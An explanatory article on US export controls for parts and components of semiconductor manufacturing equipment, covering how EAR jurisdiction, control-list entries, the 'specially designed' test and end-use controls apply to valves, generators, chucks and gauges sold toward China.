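# US export controls on parts and components of chipmaking equipment

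## The parts of a chipmaking tool and the reach of US export law

The United States restricts exports to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. Since October 2022, the restrictions have also covered many of the parts inside those machines, the making of such machines in China, and the help that Americans may give to Chinese chip plants. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial and dual-use (both civil and military) goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

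The stated reason for the controls is mainly military. In the first rule of the series, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) linked advanced chips to nuclear explosion modelling, missile simulation and surveillance, and said it aimed to limit China's ability to make such chips. Parts have since become more prominent. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes controls on equipment "and related parts and components" as central to countering China's plans for advanced-chip production.

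A company that makes vacuum valves in Switzerland or power supplies in Colorado needs to know whether US export law applies when it ships a particular part to a particular buyer. That depends partly on what the part is and what it does.

### Inside a plasma etch tool

A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. At many steps, it removes material from the areas that a pattern leaves exposed, using a plasma etch tool that works with electrically charged gas. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and AMEC and Naura in China sell these tools. These toolmakers design the chamber, the process and the whole machine, but buy many of the subsystems (self-contained units such as a pump or a power generator) from specialists.

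The gas delivery system, or gas box, mixes the etching gases and meters each one through a flow controller. Horiba and Fujikin in Japan and MKS and Brooks Instrument in the United States make flow controllers, while American contract builders such as Ichor and Ultra Clean assemble whole gas boxes. Small valves open and shut the gas lines, and Fujikin is a typical maker of these. A much larger valve between the chamber and the pump regulates the pressure, and another large valve seals the slot through which the wafer enters. VAT of Switzerland is a typical maker of these larger valves. The pressure gauge is usually a thin diaphragm that bends as the pressure changes, which alters an electrical signal. MKS and Inficon of Switzerland make these gauges. A fast-spinning turbomolecular pump draws gas out of the chamber, and a second pump behind it pushes the gas out to the exhaust system. Edwards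 in Britain, Pfeiffer in Germany and Ebara in Japan make vacuum pumps for chip plants.

The electrical side begins with the radio-frequency generator, which supplies the alternating current that turns the gas into plasma and drives charged particles down onto the wafer. A plasma is an awkward thing to power, because its electrical resistance and reactance shift whenever the gas or the pressure changes, and a mismatch reflects power back towards the generator. The matching network sits between the two and keeps adjusting its capacitors so that the power goes into the plasma. Advanced Energy and MKS in the United States, Comet in Switzerland, Trumpf in Germany and Daihen in Japan work in this field. The wafer itself lies on an electrostatic chuck, a plate with electrodes buried in ceramic, which grips it by electrical attraction and helps to control its temperature. Japanese ceramics and electronics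 companies such as Kyocera and Shinko Electric make chucks, and toolmakers make some of their own. The control electronics, finally, are circuit boards and computers that run the whole sequence. The toolmaker usually designs this system, using ordinary chips from outside suppliers. (Those chips turn out to matter a good deal, because US jurisdiction over a foreign machine can hang on a single one of them.)

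Much of this hardware is also used to make less advanced chips, and the same general kinds of pumps, gauges and valves are used in coating machines, solar-cell lines and laboratories. Inspecting a pressure gauge does not reveal which of these uses it is meant for, which is a large part of why the rules on parts are so complicated.

### Why control parts at all

A ban on finished chipmaking machines leaves a gap if their components remain on sale. A Chinese toolmaker that can buy a proven generator, pump and gauge can concentrate its engineers on the chamber and the etching process. Without those suppliers, it also has to master vacuum mechanics, technical ceramics and high-frequency power, or find someone in China who has. In its December 2024 rule, BIS treated Chinese funding of domestic toolmakers, support for chip research and construction of additional plants as responses to the existing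 restrictions on equipment and key parts.

Fabs also need spare parts for the foreign tools they bought before the restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes lithography, deposition and etching tools as needing constant part replacement, with suppliers' engineers stationed at the fabs full time. One example is the laser in a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern. When the laser runs down, an engineer replaces it with one from a specialist, either Cymer, which the Dutch toolmaker ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. The article mentions experts who think that China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year if foreign servicing ended. It casts doubt on this, since most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay, and some Chinese suppliers could step in. But parts are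 likely to be a harder problem for the fabs than labour, according to the article.

The controls also have a cost for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on its October 2022 rule and answered those on equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many commenters argued that foreign companies would "design out" American products, costing US suppliers business with little effect on China. BIS replied that it had focused the controls more tightly and that it now considered how easily a buyer could replace an item when making licensing decisions. Whether that answer is adequate depends heavily on the part.

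### Jurisdiction, then licence

Every case under the EAR depends first on whether the item is subject to the EAR, and then on whether the transaction needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that deals with jurisdiction, a company has no obligations under the EAR if neither its item nor its activity is subject to the EAR. "Subject to the EAR" means only that US export jurisdiction exists, and a great many goods within that jurisdiction can be exported to most destinations without a licence.

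An item can come under US jurisdiction in any of these ways. *Items subject to the EAR*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the first three, and the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the provisions for the last.

- Location: the item is in the United States, even if only in transit between two foreign countries.
- US origin: the item comes from the United States, wherever in the world it is now.
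- US content: the item is foreign-made but contains controlled US-origin parts, usually above a set share of its value (the de minimis rule).
- US technology: the item is foreign-made, but its production, or that of something in it, relied on specified US technology, software or equipment (the foreign direct product rules).

If a Swiss company makes a valve in Switzerland from European parts and flies it from Zurich to Shanghai, the valve is outside the EAR unless one of the foreign direct product rules applies. If the shipment changes planes in Chicago, it is subject to the EAR while it is there. The same valve made in California remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, including when a dealer in Singapore resells it. The EAR cover even purely civilian items, according to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

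The Singapore dealer's sale is a "reexport", a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The rules also cover an "in-country transfer", a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the Chinese plant that was always going to receive it does not count as a transfer, as BIS explained in December 2024, but selling it to a neighboring plant does.

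Once an item is subject to the EAR, the need for a licence can arise on any of three grounds:

- List entry: the item fits an entry on the US control list that requires a licence for the country of destination.
- End use: the seller knows that the buyer will use the item for a restricted purpose, such as making advanced chips or chipmaking tools in China.
- End user: a party to the transaction is on a US government list of restricted parties.

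These grounds are independent, so a part that passes on one can still fail on another. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know. BIS publishes a list of red flags that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. One is an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor with no manufacturing operation, when the supplier would normally customise or install that equipment for its user.

BIS also restricts what US persons (broadly, American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) may do to support advanced chip production in China. This restriction can apply even when the item they are helping with is not subject to the EAR.

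### Codes, lists and country groups

Each entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. Lettered paragraphs within an entry describe specific items, so paragraph c of 3B001 covers certain etching equipment. Codes for the matching software and technology replace the B with a D or an E, as in 3D001 and 3E001. Several equipment entries also cover parts that are "specially designed" for the equipment, which is a legal test with its own exceptions. Older documents often refer to 3B090, an entry that BIS created for chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later, BIS moved its contents into 3B001 and 3B002 because it thought that using existing codes would make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide.

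EAR99 covers items that are subject to the EAR but not listed in any entry. Standard screws and rubber seals are usually EAR99. Most exports of EAR99 items don't need a licence, but some may require one because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do with the item.

The Entity List names foreign parties that generally cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. Some entries long predate the present controls. Of the 28 Chinese entities whose restrictions BIS tightened in October 2022, four had been listed since 2015 over supercomputers that the agency believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities. In December 2024 BIS used the list against companies involved in making advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, partly because exporters had asked it to name them publicly instead of leaving each seller to identify them. For some of these companies, known as Footnote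 5 entities, a listing also extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made equipment and parts.

Country groups do the same for destinations. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in a client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The equipment rules usually add Macau by name. BIS extended the 2022 controls to Macau in January 2023 because it is a special administrative region of China and goods might pass through it to the mainland.

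An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one, depending on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it; under case-by-case review, BIS starts without a fixed answer. The October 2022 rule applied a presumption of denial to most applications for the newly listed items. It made an exception for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in certain other, mostly allied, countries. For those plants, BIS would consider the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. The review policy can also change while the licence requirement stays in place. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for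 certain chips going to China and Macau.

### The rules since October 2022

BIS made most of these changes through interim final rules, which can bind companies before the agency has addressed public comments. ChinaTalk finds no substantive update to the equipment controls since December 2024, and BIS's later rules deal mainly with chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers data centres, chip exports and foundries, and Morrison Foerster list no change to equipment entries among the rule's main provisions.

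The rule from this later period that most directly affects parts suppliers concerns ownership and is not currently in force. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, which would have restricted sales to businesses that are not themselves listed. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

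| Published | What the rule changed for equipment and parts |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 (in force in stages from 7 October) | Created 3B090, the end-use controls on making advanced chips and tools in China, and the controls on support by US persons |
| 25 October 2023 (mostly in force from 17 November) | Moved 3B090 into 3B001 and 3B002, added more types of equipment, and widened the destinations to all of Country Group D:5 and Macau |
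| 4 April 2024 | Corrected and clarified the 2023 rules, including the end-use control on toolmaking |
| 6 September 2024 | Added control-list entries in line with partner countries' controls, among them equipment entry 3B903 |
| 5 December 2024 (in force from 2 December, with compliance for many equipment provisions from 31 December) | Added two foreign direct product rules for equipment, related de minimis provisions and new entries 3B993 and 3B994, and widened the end-use control on toolmaking |
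| 30 September 2025 (suspended from 10 November 2025 until 10 January 2027) | Extended end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies |

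## When a part is controlled by what it is

Few of the subsystems inside an etch tool have their own control-list entry. The entries for chipmaking mostly describe whole machines, and they cover parts through a phrase in the heading that adds whatever is "specially designed" for those machines. One exception, paragraph e of 3B001, covers certain central handling systems, which move wafers between process chambers under vacuum. But a company that makes valves or generators usually has to find out which machines use its product and how the US list treats those machines.

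### How the entries came to cover parts

The first new entry, 3B090, covered deposition tools, which lay down the thin films in a chip, and parts specially designed for them. One of its paragraphs covered tools that fill narrow gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void wider than 3 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted that paragraph when it answered comments in 2023.

BIS changed some of these controls when it moved them into 3B001 and 3B002 in October 2023. The paragraph on cobalt electroplating became 3B001.d.1. BIS added electroless plating, which deposits the metal without an outside current, because a commenter had pointed out that it could achieve the same result. BIS also added a note clarifying that the paragraph covers wafer-processing equipment, and not necessarily other machines that plate with cobalt.

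The headings of 3B001 and 3B002 extend to specially designed "components" and "accessories", but not to "parts". The EAR define a component as an assembled item that is useful only with a larger machine, a part as a single unassembled piece, and an accessory as an optional addition that makes the machine more useful. On a literal reading, a matching network made for a controlled etch tool is a component and falls under 3B001, while the solid silicon ring that surrounds the wafer in the same tool is a part and does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably did not intend this result, since it wrote repeatedly of controlling "parts and components" in its December 2024 rule. A supplier that wants to rely on the gap would be wise to request a formal classification first.

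That December rule also split the list. BIS kept 3B001 for machines it regards as exclusively or specifically for advanced-node chips, and created 3B993 and 3B994 for machines that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. It moved seven types of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including tools that etch very deep and narrow holes, some annealing and cleaning equipment, and the less precise deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. 3B994 covers certain ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties, and some optical measuring instruments. BIS decided not to impose a countrywide licence requirement on machines in the two new categories, so whether a sale to China needs a licence depends on the buyer and the use.

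As first published, the headings of 3B993 and 3B994 covered only equipment. A component made solely for one of the relocated etch tools was therefore no longer covered by 3B001, and apparently no new entry covered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added specially designed components and accessories to both headings on 16 January 2025, to make them consistent with 3B001 and 3B002. Compliance was due from 31 January.

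BIS took a different approach to upgrades for lithography machines in the same rule. Paragraph 3B001.f.6 covers any commodity "designed or modified" to give an immersion lithography machine both finer resolution and a better overlay (the alignment of one printed layer with the next) of 1.5 nanometres or less. A matching paragraph in 3B993 covers upgrades that bring the overlay to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Another, from December 2024, covers anything designed or modified to raise the output of controlled deep-ultraviolet machines by more than 1%. BIS explained that the resolution and overlay paragraphs were for items that would not otherwise count as specially designed components. The exclusions in the specially designed test do not apply to controls that use the words "designed or modified".

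| Entry | What the heading covers besides the machines | Where the entry itself requires a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3B090 (October 2022 to November 2023) | Specially designed parts | China, and Macau from January 2023 |
| 3B001 | Specially designed components and accessories | Advanced-chip paragraphs: Macau and Country Group D:5. Two kinds of dry-etch tool and extreme-ultraviolet masks: all destinations. Most older paragraphs: a wider group of countries, including China |
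| 3B002 | Specially designed components and accessories | Inspection equipment for extreme-ultraviolet masks: Macau and Country Group D:5. Other paragraphs: a wider group of countries, including China |
| 3B993 and 3B994 | Specially designed components and accessories, since January 2025 | No country-wide requirement for China; depends on the buyer and the use |
| 3B991 and 3B992 (ordinary chipmaking and test equipment) | Specially designed parts, components and accessories | Only countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea |

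The licence tables in 3B001 list machines by paragraph and have no separate line for components, so the natural reading is that a component needs a licence wherever its machine does. Some older paragraphs of 3B001 allow shipments worth up to $500 without a licence. The advanced-chip paragraphs do not, and almost no other licence exception is available for items under those paragraphs when they are shipped to China.

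### The specially designed test

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "specially designed" in two stages, which export lawyers call catch and release. The definition dates from 2013, when the US government was moving many military parts from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's and did not want to control every bolt on a fighter aircraft.

The definition catches an item that meets either of these conditions:

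- Performance: as a result of its development, the item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the control-list entry.
- Use: the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with something on the list.

The use condition is extremely broad. It takes in nearly everything inside a controlled etch tool, down to the screws, whatever the designer had in mind. So most of the work falls to the release stage, where any one of six grounds is enough to free a part:

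1. Official ruling: the government has already classified the part, in a formal decision cleared between agencies, as EAR99 or under a paragraph that does not use the specially designed test.
2. Minor hardware: the part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder, whatever its form or fit.
3. Equivalence: the part has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item in another machine. That machine must be, or have been, in production, and must be either unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only.
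4. Mixed purpose: the maker developed the part knowing that it would go into listed machines and also into machines that are unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only.
5. General purpose: the maker developed the part without any particular machine, or type of machine, in mind.
6. Uncontrolled purpose: the maker developed the part only for EAR99 items, or for a mixture of EAR99 items and items under anti-terrorism controls only.

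Equivalence is the most useful ground for subsystems, because a supplier can prove it from a parts list without reconstructing what its engineers were thinking. "Form" means the part's shape and materials, and "fit" means how it connects to the rest of the machine. A part is still "equivalent" if the maker changed its form solely to make it fit. So a generator with a different bracket or connector is still equivalent, but one that pulses faster is not, because its performance has changed. The other machine can be a discontinued model but not a prototype, and the definition doesn't require it to be American.

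This ground for release is broad because it refers to anti-terrorism controls. 3B991 covers much ordinary etching and deposition equipment and controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons. A part can therefore be released if it is used in just one 3B991 machine in production, even if it also goes into the most advanced tools.

Machines in 3B993 and 3B994 can't release a part, because BIS also controls them for regional stability. When BIS added new types of machine to those entries in December 2024, it reduced the number of machines that can release a part. A part that had been released only because of one of the added machines apparently lost its release, even though neither the part nor its use had changed.

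The grounds that depend on the maker's purpose need evidence from when the part was developed, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. A company that bought a product line twenty years ago may have none of these.

Release from 3B001 does not finish the job, because the supplier still has to check the part against the lower entries.

### Four parts classified

Before applying any of this, an exporter has to look for an entry that describes the part itself. For vacuum hardware, the likely ones are older non-proliferation entries unrelated to chips, because plants that enrich uranium or make chemical weapons also move corrosive gases through valves and pumps and measure their pressure. The four classifications below are for typical products subject to the EAR. They are not BIS rulings, and a different model could be classified differently.

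#### A standard gate valve

Suppose a Californian company sells the same stainless-steel gate valve for etch tools, coating machines and laboratory vacuum systems. Entry 2B350, for chemical plants, covers valves mainly where the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of resistant materials such as high-nickel alloys, fluoropolymers, glass, tantalum or titanium, so ordinary stainless steel does not qualify. A nuclear entry, 2A226, covers bellows-sealed valves of 5 millimetres or more that are made wholly of, or lined with, aluminium, nickel or a high-nickel alloy. A version with an aluminium body would therefore need to be checked against 2A226, though stainless-steel internal parts would normally take it outside the entry.

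That leaves the chipmaking entries. The valve is for use in a controlled etch tool, so it meets the definition, but it is excluded by equivalence because the same valve is used in laboratory systems that are in production and are not listed in any entry. It is therefore EAR99, and a new flange for a particular toolmaker would not change that classification.

Pumps need the same kind of check. Entry 2B350 covers vacuum pumps above 5 cubic metres an hour if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of listed materials. The nuclear entry, 2B231, covers vacuum pumps with an inlet of at least 380 millimetres and a speed of at least 15 cubic metres a second. The turbomolecular pump on an etch chamber is normally well below that size.

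#### A radio-frequency generator sold to many toolmakers

The older entries pose little problem for the generator. 3A225 covers frequency changers, meaning multiphase supplies that can drive motors such as those in uranium centrifuges, and a plasma generator is not that kind of supply.

Under the specially designed test, the number of customers does not matter in itself. If five toolmakers buy the same model of generator and all of them put it into 3B001 machines, equivalence does not exclude it, and the generator is a 3B001 component unless the supplier can show that it developed the model for wider use. If just one of the five puts it into an ordinary 3B991 etcher that is in production, 3B001 does not cover any unit of that model, even those that go into the most advanced tools. The generator then probably belongs in 3B991, or is EAR99 if it also powers coating machines that are not listed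 in any entry. Neither classification on its own requires a licence for China.

Suppose a toolmaker commissions a version with much faster pulsing for its next controlled etch tool. This version has no equivalent, so it is a 3B001 component. If an ordinary machine using the same version later goes into production, the release becomes available and the version may stop being a 3B001 component. In practice, a supplier often doesn't know how its customers classify their machines and has to ask.

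#### A chuck made for one controlled etch tool

This is the easy case. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c describes a class of etch tool largely by its subsystems. The tool must have:

- a radio-frequency power source with at least one pulsed output;
- one or more gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds;
- an electrostatic chuck with at least 20 individually controllable temperature elements.

A chuck with 24 such elements, developed for one of these tools and used in nothing else, is a 3B001 component because it meets both the performance and use conditions and none of the release grounds applies. The tool is one of the two kinds of dry-etch tool controlled worldwide, so the chuck presumably needs authorisation for every destination, although a licence exception covers some countries with equivalent controls. A replacement chuck for a fab in China needs a licence, as does a new one for a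 toolmaker.

3B993.c.3 covers etch tools with at least 10 temperature elements and gas valves that switch in less than 500 milliseconds. A 12-element chuck made only for one of those tools is a 3B993 component, and it has no country-wide licence requirement for China.

#### A capacitance pressure gauge

The gauge looks like the most ordinary of the four, with uses from chip plants to freeze-drying. It is also the one most likely to need a licence for China whatever machine it goes into, because of a nuclear entry. 2B230 covers pressure transducers that can measure absolute pressure and meet these conditions:

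- Materials: the sensing element consists of, or has the protection of, aluminium, an aluminium alloy, aluminium oxide, nickel, an alloy with more than 60% nickel, or a fully fluorinated polymer. The same goes for any seal that is essential to the element and touches the gas.
- Range and accuracy: the full scale is below 13 kilopascals, with an accuracy better than 1% of full scale. (For gauges with a larger range, the accuracy must be better than 130 pascals at 13 kilopascals.)

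High-nickel alloy and alumina ceramic survive both uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, and etching gases. A typical pressure gauge for an etch chamber has a diaphragm made of one of these materials, a full scale of about 1.3 kilopascals or less, and an accuracy of about half a percent or better. It falls within 2B230, so an exporter needs a licence to send it to China.

This result doesn't depend on the specially designed test, so it doesn't matter that thousands of uncontrolled machines use the same gauge. A gauge already installed in a finished tool is generally classified with the tool, but a spare shipped separately is not. If a gauge falls outside 2B230, perhaps because its diaphragm is stainless steel, it goes through the same analysis as the gate valve and is probably EAR99.

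### Whether the test lets too much through

Critics of the test can point out that the generator is one of the subsystems a Chinese toolmaker most needs to buy, yet its use in a single ordinary etcher is enough to release it from control. The 24-element chuck stays under control, although it may be of little use to a toolmaker whose chamber is a different shape. The test measures how widely machines share a part, which is a poor guide to how much a buyer depends on it. Subsystem suppliers make money by selling the same product to many customers, so most shared valves, pumps and generators are likely to qualify for release.

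The argument against a wider test is that it would cover ordinary industrial goods. If use in a controlled tool were enough, with no release for equivalence, the Californian gate valve would need a licence to be shipped to a Chinese coating plant or university laboratory, while a foreign competitor could ship a similar valve without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to review the applications, most of which would concern harmless buyers. BIS already excludes quartz furnace tubes, liners and wafer cassettes from 3B991 by name, even though they are made specifically for chip equipment. In its 2023 answers to comments, it described its approach as a "scalpel", meant to restrict military modernisation without unduly interfering with trade. BIS was defending the equipment controls as a whole, but the same reasoning supports a narrow test for parts.

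This reply is strong, but it doesn't show that the present test is the best available. BIS could confine a wider test to China and the other D:5 destinations, as it did with most of the advanced-chip paragraphs, and sales to Germany or Korea would continue as before. Even so, the burden on ordinary goods would be greatest in China. A broader definition would also have effects elsewhere, because it would increase the controlled US-origin content of Japanese and European tools.

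A better option is probably to list important subsystems by their performance, as 2B230 does for gauges and as BIS has done for lithography upgrades. For example, an entry for generators above a certain pulsing speed would apply no matter how many machines shared the generator, and BIS could set the threshold to leave out the models that coating plants use. Suppliers also wouldn't have to trace every customer's machine. But each type of subsystem needs its own technical work, and the thresholds go out of date. Any such entry will also catch some innocent buyers, as 2B230 does when a drug company in China orders a gauge for a freeze-dryer. For now, most shared subsystems have no such entry, and BIS relies on controls over the buyer and the use to stop those subsystems from reaching advanced fabs and toolmakers in China.

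## When a part is controlled by who will use it and for what

A plasma generator that 3B001 does not cover, because an ordinary etcher also uses it, can still need a licence for China if the seller knows where it is going. The main provision is section 744.23 of the EAR, whose current text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Two of its controls matter to parts suppliers: the chip-plant control, which covers goods for factories that make advanced-node chips, and the toolmaking control, which covers goods for developing or producing chipmaking equipment and its components.

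The chip-plant control covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 screws, while the toolmaking control now covers only items with an entry on the control list. A company that sells EAR99 valves therefore faces tighter controls on sales to Chinese chip plants than to Chinese toolmakers, unless the toolmaker is on the Entity List.

### Goods for an advanced chip plant

A logic chip counts as advanced-node if its maker uses non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. For NAND flash memory, the threshold is 128 layers. For DRAM, the working memory in computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a test based on line width in December 2024 with tests based on the size and density of the memory cells. BIS explained that under the old test, a plant could pack in much more memory by redesigning or stacking the cells without crossing the line-width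 threshold.

An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a plant in Macau or Country Group D:5 that makes advanced-node chips. This covers a replacement valve for an etch tool in such a plant, but presumably not canteen equipment, which isn't used to make chips. The control also excludes packaging, assembly and testing, as long as those steps don't change the technology level of the chip.

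BIS treats each building as a separate plant. A Chinese chipmaker with an advanced fab and an older one on the same site can therefore buy EAR99 valves for the older fab without a licence. But if the buildings are connected so that chip production can run across both, the seller has to treat them as one plant, unless it can show that the destination building makes no advanced-node chips. BIS advises sellers to ask it for an advisory opinion.

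Sellers often don't know what a plant makes. In that case, the licence requirement is narrower and covers only the equipment, materials, software and technology listed in Category 3, the electronics chapter of the control list. That includes a generator classified under 3B991 but not an EAR99 valve. The generator's seller has a strong reason to find out what the plant makes, because a seller who doesn't know must apply for a licence. The valve's seller has much less reason to ask.

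BIS reviews applications under section 744.23 according to the buyer:

- Chinese-headquartered buyers generally face a presumption of denial.
- Buyers headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6 get a presumption of approval, provided that no company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of them. The two groups consist mostly of allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan.
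- BIS decides case by case if a foreign-made item that needs no licence under the section performs the same function.

The last of these policies could help the Californian valve company, because a Swiss competitor may well sell a valve that does the same job. But the Californian company still has to apply for a license and wait for a decision.

### Goods for a Chinese toolmaker

BIS has rewritten the toolmaking control several times. The 2022 version was the broadest, covering any item subject to the EAR that the seller knew would be used to develop or produce listed chipmaking equipment, parts or components in China, regardless of who owned the factory. An American company needed a licence to send even an EAR99 bolt to an etcher factory in China.

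| Version | Items covered | Whose toolmaking | Goods sent through a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 | Anyone's, in China | No express provision |
| October 2023 | Only items with an entry on the control list | Anyone's, in Macau or Country Group D:5, for front-end equipment | No express provision until April 2024 |
| December 2024 | Only items with an entry on the control list | Anyone's in Macau or Country Group D:5, and that of companies headquartered there wherever they work | Covered if the toolmaking is by a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 |

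The October 2023 change exempted EAR99 parts, which matters a great deal to makers of valves, fittings and seals, but the exemption does not cover the generator. An entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons is still on the control list, so a 3B991 generator needs a licence when it goes to a Chinese toolmaker, even though its classification alone requires none for China. The word "item" in the EAR also includes software and technology, so drawings and process instructions need the same check.

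The toolmaking control also applies when the buyer makes less advanced equipment, such as ordinary 3B991 machines. It therefore covers a Chinese company that builds etchers only for older chips, even though the chip-plant control doesn't cover a Chinese plant that uses those etchers to make older chips. There is a reasonable case for this apparent inconsistency, because a toolmaker that learns to build a reliable ordinary etcher has learned much of what it needs for a better one. BIS described its December 2024 changes to this control as addressing China's effort to build its own supply chain for chipmaking, which goes well beyond the most advanced machines.

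The 2023 version of the control applied only to "front-end" equipment, which builds circuits on the wafer, and not to "back-end" equipment, which packages and tests finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that condition in December 2024. The agency wanted to spare exporters arguments over whether a machine was front-end, and it thought buyers might order goods for back-end machines and then put them into front-end machines covered by the same entry. It also extended the control to the making of equipment in 3B903 (certain electron microscopes for imaging chips), 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994.

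#### Parts that travel through a third country

Suppose an American company ships a 3B991 generator to Malaysia, where a contractor builds it into a power cabinet for an etch tool that a Chinese company is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), the April correction rule, added language on indirect supply, and exporters asked whether it applied to intermediate stages of production like the cabinet. BIS rewrote the provision that December. It now covers a listed item "either in its original form or as subsequently incorporated into a foreign-made item", if the item is for chipmaking equipment that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country is developing or producing. The generator therefore needs a licence when it leaves for Malaysia.

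This provision applies even if the finished tool is not subject to the EAR and never goes to China. If a Chinese toolmaker opens a factory in Singapore to serve customers in Europe, listed American parts for that factory need a licence. The provision does not cover a Japanese toolmaker's factory in Japan, even if it sells its machines to China.

The rule is harder to apply when a Malaysian contractor with no Chinese owner builds entire machines to a Chinese company's design. The Chinese company develops the machines and the contractor produces them. The EAR count everything before serial production as development, including building and testing prototypes, so a generator for a prototype appears to need a licence. The text is less clear about a generator for the two-hundredth copy of a settled design, because the only company producing anything is Malaysian. An exporter could argue that no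 licence is necessary, but this would be a considerable risk given the provision's purpose, and it would be better to ask BIS first.

### Parts made in China for foreign toolmakers

Toolmakers outside China also buy components made there. If a workshop in Suzhou machines vacuum chambers for an American toolmaker, it is producing components of chipmaking equipment in China, so listed items sent to it for that work would ordinarily need a licence.

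BIS created a temporary general licence for this trade in October 2023. A general licence lets any company that meets its conditions proceed without applying. This one applies when a Chinese company develops or produces the goods at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6. It covers items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, along with some of the equipment, software and technology that BIS listed in December 2024. For example, an American toolmaker can use it to send the Suzhou workshop drawings for an ordinary 3B991 component, but drawings for a 3B001 component generally need their own licence.

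The Bureau of Industry and Security's General Order No. 4 also limits the permission to overcoming the toolmaking control. The permission doesn't override the restrictions that apply if the workshop is on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that the general licence was meant to give toolmakers more time to find suppliers outside arms-embargoed countries or to obtain individual licences. The bureau first set it to expire at the end of 2025, then in December 2024 extended it to 31 December 2026. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips amended ten parts of the EAR, but not Part 736, which contains the general licence. Unless it is extended again, the licence will expire in less than four weeks.

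If BIS lets the permission lapse, the toolmakers will need individual licences. On a literal reading of the review policy, a Chinese-owned workshop would face a presumption of denial, while a workshop owned by the foreign toolmaker would get a presumption of approval. BIS could soften this by treating the foreign toolmaker as the real end user. The security argument for letting the permission lapse is that a workshop that learns to make good chambers for an American company can also sell them to a Chinese one. However, some toolmakers will not have replaced every Chinese supplier in time, and even a missing bracket can hold up a machine.

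### What the seller has to know

Both controls depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them. A salesperson who tells a customer not to mention the end use therefore gives BIS evidence of such avoidance. If there are no warning signs, a seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it.

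This standard suits large machines better than parts. When a commenter doubted that the US government could track equipment after it reached China, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help run it. Those employees will usually notice if a plant starts making a different kind of chip, but a company that ships 50 valves to a warehouse has no staff there to see how they are used.

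In December 2024 BIS added eight red flags to its guidance. Apart from the distributor with no factory and the connected buildings, these are the situations that a parts supplier is most likely to meet:

- Mismatch: a plant that supposedly makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced-node chips.
- Doubtful history: a customer wants service or an upgrade for a controlled item, and the supplier can't tell whether the item was licensed when it was originally shipped.
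- Alteration: a customer wants maintenance for a machine that someone else has modified for a more advanced use, one that would normally need a licence.
- Familiar people: a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, especially if the supplier used to sell similar goods to the listed company.
- Familiar design: a new customer orders an item that the supplier designed or modified for a customer that is now on the Entity List.

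(The remaining one concerns foreign-made equipment that contains a chip.)

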